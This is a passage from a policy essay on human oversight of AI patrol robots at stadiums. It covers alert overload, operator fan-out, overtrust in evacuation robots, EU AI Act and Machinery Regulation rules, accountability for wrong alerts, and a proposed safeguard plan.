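Skitka's aid was nearly always right, but if most alerts are false, the greater danger is that people stop taking them seriously. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, writes that many people do nothing when a building alarm sounds because they assume it is false. During the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after it began.

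Distrust makes people ignore good advice as well as bad. In an online simulation reported in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020), a robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a pointless detour. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to lead them out. When nobody else was in sight, 75% followed the robot that had gone directly, but only 60% followed the one that had made the detour, although its directions to the exit were just as good.

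A little distrust of a machine can help. In Skitka's experiment, students who believed that the aid was often wrong followed fewer of its wrong instructions. But they could check the gauges instead, whereas control-room staff who stop believing the alerts have only the video, which they may not have time to watch.

Ignoring alerts can even be reasonable. During the Olympics, the Paris metro received about 149 alerts for every useful one. If each took 30 seconds to review, finding a useful one would take about 75 minutes, and a reviewer with other duties might reasonably spend that time watching the busiest gate instead. Reducing false alerts would shorten the search, which an instruction to treat every alert as real would not do.

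False alerts also slow the response to real ones. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds per alert and ten are already waiting, nobody will look at a new one for five minutes. In Cannes, the officers never caught up with the queue.

More precise software therefore changes which mistake reviewers are likely to make. They are likely to dismiss a real event when it is the only one in 150 alerts, and to accept the one false alert when the other 99 in 100 are correct. Staff need retraining when the software improves, because their old habits may no longer suit it.

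### How many robots can one person supervise?

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again.

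fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can patrol for 40 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 40 ÷ 20 + 1 = 3. While the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other two robots, the first one uses up its 40 seconds and needs attention again.

Three robots would keep that operator busy 100% of the time, and two would do so 67% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, so two robots is the safer number.

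False alarms further reduce the number of robots one operator can supervise. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the basic formula ignores them. Suppose each robot has five cameras and raises 18 false alerts an hour, the earlier estimate for software with a 1% false positive rate. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 15% of the operator's time per robot, on top of the 33% for supervising its movement. Two robots would then keep the operator busy 97% of the time, so the operator could supervise only one if the workload had to stay below 70%.

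Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a robot spends waiting because the operator is busy elsewhere or has not noticed that it needs help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the first example gives 40 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 2. In their simulation of military drones, including waiting time cut the predicted number by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed attention. The reduction was 36% even with highly automated drones.

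*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who misjudges this time will check the robot too often or too late. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes the opposite, that the largest workable team always equals or exceeds the standard estimate. The findings may differ because the robots' jobs differ. Its simulated robots surveyed an area, so waiting only meant they got less done. A patrol robot that has to wait may be blocking an exit or filming somebody who needs help, so a stadium should use the lower estimates.

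Crowds also shorten neglect time, because a robot surrounded by moving people needs help more often. For a teleoperated robot, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is about one. Guadalupe assigns each robot dog its own officer, which fits this result.

### Following a robot in an emergency

Members of the public can also trust a machine too much. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot, an experiment described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and drove in circles. Artificial smoke then set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come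 in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, the team's paper, reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the team recruited 30 people, that two were excluded for unrelated reasons, and that two more stayed in the room. Counting the two who stayed, 93% followed the robot, so "all" is a slight overstatement. The remaining volunteers seem to have taken part in variations of the experiment. When the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, people began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

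The volunteers knew that they were in an experiment, however, and may have assumed that a university's robot would not lead them into danger. They also saw no crowd going the other way. Nayyar and Wagner added one in their simulation, which had 480 paid online participants, about 60 in each condition. They also compared a robot that led people all the way to the exit with a series of stationary robots that pointed the way. The table gives the share of people who followed the robots:

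| Situation | One robot leads | Several robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd runs the other way, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd runs the other way, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

The crowd had a larger effect than the mistake, and robots that only pointed had almost no influence against the crowd. This is discouraging for organisers who plan to station robots at junctions to redirect fans.

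More people followed a robot when it gave a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) repeated the hardest case for a leading robot, in which there was a crowd and the robot had already made a mistake, with 240 new participants. When the robot was silent, 12% had followed it. When it said that it knew the closest exit, 44% did, although both exits were equally far away. A longer explanation persuaded no more people and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

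Many more people followed the robot in the staged fire than on a screen. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests this may be because people who feel in danger hand over responsibility more readily. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways, including the building and the participants. Wagner, who worked on both, says that physical tests of the simulation results have been mixed. He also cites another team's physical robot, which influenced only about 12% of evacuees.

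These results do not establish what share of a stadium crowd would follow a robot, but even a small share could be dangerous. If 12% of the 10,000 people in a stand followed one to a locked gate, 1,200 people would press against it, and others might follow because the group seemed to know where it was going.

Research on robots' authority offers little further guidance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people comply more with a security-guard robot that seems human-like, but it also cites mixed results on whether authority makes a robot more persuasive.

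Wagner wants evacuation robots to act as authority figures, with flashing lights and forceful gestures, because people otherwise hesitate to leave. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) favours robots that keep out of evacuees' way, citing overtrust and legal liability. Keeping out of the way is the better default for a patrol robot, since nobody has shown that one can guide a crowd safely. Wagner would probably agree, because his first principle is that having no evacuation robot is better than having one that increases the risk.

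Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* But a robot can indicate only the faults it can detect. A robot with an out-of-date map could send people to a closed exit without warning them, so a person who knows which exits are open should decide what it tells the crowd.

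### Can human oversight make a flawed system look safe?

Putting a person in charge is the usual answer to problems like these, and Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that governments rely on it too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow the use of faulty or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
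2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.
4. The person's presence nevertheless reassures the public, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
5. Requiring human oversight therefore legitimises flawed algorithms without fixing them.

Reviewers' reliability depends partly on how they work, so supporters of oversight can challenge the claim that reviewers are unreliable. Training reduced commission errors in Skitka's second experiment, and test cases helped Becker's students find rare targets. Limiting workload should help too. Green himself said in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, *Green*, 2025). An agency could reduce that workload by hiring more reviewers or buying software that raises fewer false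 alerts.

Green doubts that training and better design will reliably solve the problem, and the experiments partly support him. The same training did not reduce omission errors, and the test cases helped most with targets that resembled them. Still, "cannot do so reliably" is too sweeping as a general rule, because the reviewers in Baltimore County were right and the Met's reviewers became more sceptical with experience.

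His point about reassurance is harder to answer, because it holds even where oversight sometimes works. After the Kenwood incident, the superintendent defended the software by saying that people were there to check its alerts. The superintendent could have said the same however many mistakes the software made, and without any evidence of how well people check.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The agency could still rely on training, better screens and lighter workloads if someone had measured their effects. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Under Green's proposal, a police force that wanted to use a patrol robot would have to test its own reviewers, at the alert rate they would face on a match day, before citing them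 as a safeguard.

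## The EU AI Act applied to a patrol robot

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A robot patrolling a football stadium for the police in an EU country might use software that counts people, spots abandoned bags, flags fights and "suspicious behaviour", infers emotions and matches faces against a watchlist. The Act treats these functions differently, and some of those most likely to prompt an urgent response from an officer may not count as high-risk.

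Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. Article 6 and Annex III class certain other uses as high-risk, which means they are allowed but subject to most of the Act's duties. The Act leaves other uses largely unregulated, though data protection law and national police law still apply to them. A system's class depends on the purpose intended by its provider, usually the manufacturer. The police force that uses the system is the "deployer".

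The fullest guide to these classes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a benchmark, although they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. If the draft is right, the robot's functions fall into these classes:

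| Function | Class | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people | Not high-risk | No entry in Annex III |
| Spotting abandoned bags | Not high-risk | No entry in Annex III |
| Flagging fights | Generally not high-risk if the software only detects movements | Annex III, point 1(c), if it infers anger |
| Flagging "suspicious behaviour" | Depends on what the software infers | Annex III, points 1(c), 6(d) and 6(e); Article 5(1)(d) |
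| Inferring emotion | High-risk for spectators, mostly prohibited for staff | Annex III, point 1(c); Article 5(1)(f) |
| Matching faces | Live police use prohibited with exceptions; most other remote use high-risk | Article 5(1)(h); Annex III, point 1(a) |

The police cannot avoid the high-risk rules by promising that an officer will check every alert, because the classification depends on what the system is for, and human review does not change that. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

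### Places, objects and faces

Counting people is outside the high-risk list because the software detects people without identifying them. Software may also predict risk areas at sports events and concerts from crowd density, as long as it does not profile individuals. A bag detector recognises objects and needs no data about anyone's body. Detecting most of the eight events in the French trial law would fall outside the list for the same reasons.

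Face matching is the most heavily regulated function. Article 5(1)(h) bans live face matching by police in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also permit these uses. The police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. Searching a crowd for everyone on a general watchlist, as the Metropolitan Police does in London, would be unlikely to fit these exceptions.

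If the stadium company used the robot for its own purposes, to find banned fans, the Act's prohibition would not apply, because it covers only law enforcement. The system would still be high-risk under point 1(a), which covers remote biometric identification. The European Commission does not classify a face check for banned fans at the stadium entrance as high-risk, because people actively step in front of the camera. That is generous, since a fan with a ticket has little choice. The same argument would not apply to a robot that moves through the crowd.

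### Anger or raised arms

One of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition is close to the imagined robot. In the example, cameras at a concert screen voices, faces and movements, and organisers send more security staff wherever the mood turns aggressive. This use is high-risk under point 1(c). Press reports said K9-X could detect "rising tension", a function that would probably fall under the same point if the robot worked in the EU.

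The Commission has serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. But the Act bans it only at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. Stewards are at work, so software that scored the crowd's mood would have to exclude them or rely on the safety exception.

The fight detector might face none of these rules, even if it analyses the same video and the same stick figures. The draft lists software that detects "running, raised arms, a fighting stance" among police tools that are generally not high-risk, provided it does not identify anyone. But it treats a police body camera as high-risk if the camera flags "aggressive posture" to assess whether somebody is likely to fight, because the camera is then inferring anger.

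The legal basis for the difference is recital 18 of the Act, which excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements unless the software uses them to infer an emotion or intention. This is coherent as law, but it gives the provider a lot of discretion. The same classifier could produce an alert that reads "raised arms, gate 4" or "aggressive man, gate 4", and an officer would probably respond to both in much the same way. A provider still cannot escape the rules by calling anger an "attitude", and the authorities can fine one that misclassifies a system to avoid them.

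Software that detects "suspicious behaviour" is harder to classify because the phrase can describe several kinds of system. A rule that flags anyone who stands near a gate for ten minutes infers nothing about them and probably falls outside Annex III. Software that concludes from a man's gait that he intends to steal falls under point 1(c), which covers inferring intentions from biometric data. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits software that predicts he will commit a crime based solely on profiling him or assessing his personality.

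### Alerts that can send armed officers

The Commission's reading leaves a gap, because a wrong fight alert can bring armed police to an innocent person whether or not the software identifies them. Weapon detectors are also on the list of tools that are generally not high-risk. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover the software at Kenwood High School, although its alert led to police pointing guns at a 16-year-old.

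The Commission has a reasonable case for its position. Annex III is a closed list, and none of its entries mentions fights or unusual movement. Legislators wanted to regulate a limited set of uses, and a broad reading could impose heavy duties on harmless tools, such as software that detects running on an escalator.

The case against it starts from the draft, in which the European Commission explains that the law enforcement entries mainly concern AI that police apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. An alert about a particular man at gate 4 fits both descriptions. Point 6(e) also covers profiling to detect crime, which the draft describes as including the use of criteria to single out potential suspects from the general population. Software that flags one fan out of 50,000 as suspicious seems to do this.

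Lawyers could also disagree about whether such software uses biometric data, as La Quadrature du Net and the evaluation committee did in France. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law does, because it includes data that cannot identify anyone. But using biometric data would not by itself make a fight detector high-risk, because Annex III lists biometric software as high-risk only if it also identifies people, sorts them by sensitive characteristics or infers their emotions or intentions.

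The Commission probably has the better argument about fights, because the software reports something visible, but the high-risk reading is at least as strong for "suspicious behaviour". These provisions take effect only in December 2027, so no court has been able to apply them to a patrol robot.

Two features could make a particular robot high-risk. The first is automatic dispatch. Point 5(d) covers AI that dispatches emergency services, including the police, or prioritizes calls. It doesn't cover an alert that only reports a fight, but software that sends a patrol, or clearly recommends where to send one, is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

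The other is combination with a high-risk function. If the fight detector and the face matcher together influence a decision about one person, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. A bag detector that works separately can stay outside that system.

Without such features, the fight detector is not subject to the Act's rules on oversight, accuracy and logs. The main remaining duty concerning its reviewers is in Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the article has stated that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy. The Commission could extend the oversight, accuracy and logging rules to fight detectors without a new law by adding this use to Annex III, provided that it meets the Act's conditions.

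### What Article 14 asks for

If the robot does have a high-risk function, such as reading the crowd's mood, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected results. For a patrol robot, that should include knowing how much worse it performs at night or in a dense crowd. The clause does not require the provider to have measured this at the stadium where the robot is used.

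The people overseeing the robot must also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest remedy, since teaching people about the bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's second experiment.

The third clause is about interpreting the output correctly. A provider would have to help reviewers understand the meaning of a 90% confidence score like the one at Kenwood.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. This lets them overrule the software, but not necessarily their colleagues, as the stops at Romford showed.

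Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene or stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. SNCF's reviewers had no convenient way to do this with faulty cameras. A robot's provider has to consider the machine as well as the software, because standing still in a narrow exit may not be safe.

### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rules out the Romford arrangement, in which either someone in the control room or an officer on the street could decide to stop a person.

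A large exception to the two-person rule covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A country could therefore require two people to check a match before a steward approaches a banned fan, but only one before a police officer arrests somebody. Speed is an argument for the exception when a suspected attacker is walking towards a crowd. That argument is much weaker for an ordinary wanted person, and the Act does not limit the exception to emergencies.

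The Act has no equivalent rule for alerts about emotions, fights or suspicious behaviour, although these are harder to verify.

### What the police must do

Under Article 26, police who deploy a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. For face matching, Article 12 requires the system to log who verified each result. It does not specifically require other functions to record who reviewed an alert or for how long, so an investigator might be able to reconstruct what the software did but not how carefully anyone checked it.

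Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The police would have to describe who might be affected and how, what human oversight they plan, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They can reuse parts of their data protection assessment. A private stadium company would usually be exempt unless it provided a public service.

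If the police identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report it within 15 days, or within 10 after a death. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest after a false match might qualify, but hundreds of false alerts that reviewers dismissed probably would not, even if handling them left the reviewers too busy to notice a real emergency.

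### Which dates apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. The dates that matter for the robot are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions in Article 5 and the first version of the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including telling people about emotion recognition, with an exception for lawful crime detection |
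| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI safety requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole model, not just the units already sold. If a manufacturer first sells a mood-reading robot in November 2027, a private stadium company could buy a new unit of the same model in 2029, and neither company would have to follow the high-risk rules. If the robot was intended for the police, the manufacturer and the force would have to comply by August 2030.

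In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls this "a loophole" and warns that it rewards companies for selling risky systems early. His warning is sound for private buyers. The problem is less serious for police robots, although more than three years is a long time to wait for basic safeguards.

### Supervising the machine itself

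The AI Act mainly covers the inferences the robot's software makes about people. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to address the risk of the machine physically injuring someone.

A robot that can travel safely without constant input from an operator is "autonomous mobile machinery". Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor remotely receive information and stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation and movement, and must get a warning of dangerous situations that need intervention. The robot must not be able to operate when this function is switched off.

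These requirements are more concrete than Article 14, but they would not have guaranteed that someone could stop the K5 before it hit the toddler in Palo Alto, because a supervisor does not have to watch the robot all the time. The regulation therefore also requires the robot to either work in an enclosed zone or detect nearby people and obstacles, and only detection is realistic at a stadium.

The manufacturer of a robot that an officer drives remotely, like K9-X, must ensure that it stops automatically if the driver loses control or if it receives no valid signal within a set time. The regulation also requires protection against foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard. These rules partly address the concern about the radio link in Guadalupe.

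The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and stress, taking into account the need to avoid a work rate set by the machine and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". An alarm every 30 seconds, as in Cannes, seems to count as a work rate set by the machine. But the regulation defines an operator as someone who operates, moves or maintains the machine, so the rule probably protects the robot's driver and not a reviewer who only judges its alerts.

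The regulation also excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A general-purpose robot such as Spot would probably remain covered if a police force bought it. A robot built specially for the police would not, so it could be subject to fewer product safety rules despite the police powers behind it.

The Digital Omnibus also exempted AI safety functions in machinery, such as software that keeps the robot from hitting people, from the AI Act's direct technical requirements. Eurogip, a French occupational-risk organisation, says this was to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The change leaves in place the separate Annex III rules for the robot's face matching or emotion recognition.

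### What the text leaves open

For a high-risk function, the AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible and the police to assign capable people to it. It sets no maximum number of alerts per reviewer, minimum review time or acceptable error rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but a system that scores well in the laboratory can still have very low precision at a stadium.

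This leaves much to interpretation. At the Cannes film festival, a provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the officer could still receive alarms faster than anyone could check them. An authority might argue that such oversight was not "effective" or that the officer lacked the "necessary support". Both arguments are good, but the police would have no number to plan by, and an authority might intervene only after something had gone wrong.

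The usual reply is that one law cannot set a review time for everything from job applications to stadium alerts, so technical standards should supply the detail. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to write standards that cover human oversight. A provider that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

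The standards are late, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear. Even a finished general standard is unlikely to specify how many fight alerts one officer can review in an hour, but it could usefully require the provider to state a tested limit and the police to stay within it. Neither the provider nor the police would have to follow the standard for functions outside the high-risk class.

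The law scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly bought time. Her criticism can be right even though the Act leaves a gap for behaviour alerts. A provider may face a lot of paperwork for a mood detector but avoid it for a fight detector with similar consequences. The provider doesn't have to show for either system that a reviewer can keep up with the alerts.

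### Mexico and China

The rules that apply to the robots in Guadalupe and Hangzhou mainly concern data. Mexico's general law on personal data held by public bodies, which Congress replaced in March 2025, covers police video in which people can be identified. It governs how authorities collect, use and protect this data, but it does not classify AI systems by risk or prescribe how a reviewer must check an alert.

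China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and it requires conspicuous signs. Separate measures on face recognition, in force since June 2025, require an impact assessment before use. These rules would matter if Hangxing No. 2 started recognising faces, but they barely cover the spoken warnings and traffic gestures it already makes without anyone's approval.

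## Who answers for a wrong alert, and an oversight plan for a stadium

The AI Act requires police forces to assign capable people to oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't settle who should answer when those people pass on a wrong alert. An invented case at a football stadium shows how many parties can share the responsibility.

Forty minutes before kick-off, a police officer is driving a patrol robot past gate 4. Its software mistakes a fan's folded flagpole for a gun and sends the control room the alert "possible long gun, 82%". The driver has just turned the robot away to avoid a child, so the reviewer in the control room sees only one still image, and she has four more alerts waiting. She tells the dispatcher that a man at gate 4 may have a weapon and asks for someone to check. The dispatcher radios "man with a weapon, gate 4", and two armed officers handcuff the fan at gunpoint.

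Going back along the chain from those officers, all of these people and organisations could have prevented the stop:

| Who | What they knew | What they controlled | What could have prevented the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed officers | "Man with a weapon, gate 4" | How they approached the fan | Asking who had seen the weapon |
| Dispatcher | The reviewer's doubtful message | The wording and urgency of the call | Passing on the doubt |
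| Reviewer | One still image and a score | Whether to pass the alert on | Asking for a second view |
| Robot driver | Nothing about the alert | Where the camera pointed | Turning the camera back, if anyone had asked |
| Police force | That it had never tested the software at this stadium | Staffing, settings and training | Holding a rehearsal |
| Organiser | That it had allowed folding flagpoles | The entry rules | Telling the police about the poles |
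| Manufacturer | That its software often mistook poles for guns | The software and its instructions | Fixing the fault or warning the police |

The armed officers had the least information and only seconds to use it, while the manufacturer had known about the fault for months. The officers are still accountable for how they approached the fan. But the police force should carry most of the responsibility, because it chose the software, skipped the rehearsal and gave one reviewer more alerts than she could check properly. If the manufacturer hid the fault, it should share the blame.

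### Blaming the nearest person

Public blame may fall differently. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an accident, who had little control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, even though a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters.

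Another example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may well have been looking at her phone. Elish argues that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an instant, and that somebody else designed the job that required this of the driver.

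Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about the accidents. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident becomes public at once and the operators could see trouble but lacked the information or authority to deal with it. The stop at gate 4 fits these conditions well. Other fans would post videos of the officers within minutes, and the software's role would not be visible in them.

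The gun alert at Kenwood High School came from a fixed camera, not from a patrol robot at a mass event. It fits Elish's argument only partly, because the district at first defended the principal as well as the software. Elish also limits her argument to how the public perceives blame, particularly in America, so it cannot settle who should be legally liable.

Her argument seems to conflict with a common demand that a named human must decide. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, makes this demand in the most detail. *Accountability*, part of the group's proposed framework for regulating police robots, would require people to decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with the public, and a log to record their commands automatically. Anyone who speaks with someone through a robot would first have to identify themselves and their agency. Without such rules,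 everyone could tell the fan at gate 4 that "the system" had flagged him, and he could find nobody to answer for the alert.

The conflict largely disappears if the log also names senior people. A record of commands at gate 4 would identify the driver, who knew nothing about the alert, but not the manager who set the software's threshold or the commander who decided that one reviewer was enough. If the force records those decisions too, the officers can answer for how they treated the fan and the commander for the overloaded reviewer.

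### Where the proposals conflict

*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) divides the uses of police robots into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. Patrolling a stadium is mostly proactive policing. It is harder to justify than sending a robot towards a gunman, because no emergency has prompted it.

The Policing Project wants regulation, not individual police forces, to define the permitted uses. Ryan Calo, in Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, co-director says*, also supports using robots in situations specified in writing in advance. He warns that overusing them will make the police seem less human and damage their ties with the community. A New York state bill described by Governing would go further and ban even unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury", which, read literally, could include any robot heavy enough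 to knock over a child.

*Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that robots could reduce police misconduct by limiting face-to-face encounters, if regulation prevents new abuses. This makes sense when a robot enters a building in place of an officer. But alerts on a stadium patrol send officers towards people they would otherwise have ignored, so the number of encounters could rise.

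People also disagree about whether robots should use force. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman. Supporters of armed robots say the machines can keep officers out of danger, and that less-lethal weapons could end some incidents without a death. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, objects that the control signal may degrade or a hacker may take over. Policing Project's *Force* proposes a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal weapons on robots until there is more research. It would also bar robots from deliberately touching people or blocking their way, except in a rescue or to keep them from a hazard. A robot could then block access to a broken staircase but could not block a suspected pickpocket's path. Guadalupe's mayor promised that robots would intervene in fights, which would be hard to do under this rule.

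Europol, the EU's police agency, is keener to get robots into use. In a December 2025 report quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*, it complains that there are "no clear guidelines for autonomous operations", including for fail-safes and human oversight. It recommends a "physical sandbox" where police can test machines in realistic conditions, along with training and public consultation. According to heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting*, Europol sees such gaps as an obstacle to using robots effectively. The Policing Project responds to similar gaps with restrictions. Both could accept tests with volunteers on a closed site, but a football match would not qualify because the fans have not volunteered.

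Secrecy is also disputed. The Policing Project wants police to announce patrol locations in advance unless they document a significant reason not to. France's Défenseure des droits, an official who protects citizens' rights, proposed publishing authorisations for automated video analysis 48 hours before an event, so that people have time to go to court. Patrol robots are visible to anyone nearby, which weakens the objection police may raise that advance notice helps offenders avoid the cameras.

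The Policing Project would also require manufacturers to be able to disable robots that police use unlawfully. This would help enforce the rules, but a remote off switch is another target for hackers, and few companies would want to use it against a paying customer.

### Four robots at one match

A police force that wanted to use four robots at a match with 50,000 spectators could combine eleven safeguards, though nobody has tried all of them together. Each safeguard addresses a failure in an earlier case, but the French, Kenwood and Charles County cases involved fixed cameras, and the last two, both in Maryland, did not involve mass events.

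| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Tried or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of events that may raise an alert | Vague alerts about "suspicious behaviour" | Tried in France |
| Separate people for driving and reviewing | One officer steering and judging a crowd at once | Reported in Guadalupe, but nobody measured the effect |
| Staffing based on the alert rate in rehearsal | The overloaded officers in Cannes | Partly tried by SNCF |
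| Staged events | Missed events that nobody counted | Tried in airport baggage screening, proposed for event cameras |
| One role that may call the police | The principal's call at Kenwood | Tried in Charles County, Maryland |
| Cancellations that reach every recipient | The cancellation she overlooked | Proposed |
| Messages that state the source and the doubt | A "possible" gun that became a definite weapon | Proposed |
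| A log of every alert | A French offence record that omitted the software | Tried in France |
| A person who can switch detection off | SNCF reviewers who could not silence a faulty camera | Proposed |
| Published results | New York's unexplained subway trial | Tried in France |
| A route for complaints | Two police forces with similar robots in Monterrey | Proposed |

Each robot would have a driver who walks beside it with a stop control. Reviewers in the control room would watch the alerts and live video. Only a supervisor next to them would be allowed to call the police because of an alert. Anyone who sees a crime with their own eyes could still phone for help.

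The closed list could start with five events: overcrowding, a blocked exit, a person on the ground, an unattended bag and a possible weapon. The police would drop any event that the software handled badly in rehearsal. Fights would be harder to include. The Comité d'évaluation calls adding them to the French list delicate because the software would have to analyse behaviour. It also describes a camera trial at Willesden Green station in London, where passengers set off the aggression alert several times just by raising an arm.

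The supervisor could immediately pause any camera or type of alert, but could not add new events or redraw zones. This would spare reviewers the alerts from a faulty camera while keeping access to the settings restricted, which SNCF argues prevents misuse. Whenever the supervisor paused a camera, a steward would have to watch that area, since everyone else might assume the software was still monitoring it.

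### The rehearsal

The police could run the software at an earlier match without sending anyone in response to its alerts, and count the alerts in the busiest 15 minutes. The average over the whole match would be misleading because alerts come in bursts. The number of reviewers then follows from a short calculation:

reviewers = alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ (3,600 × 0.7)

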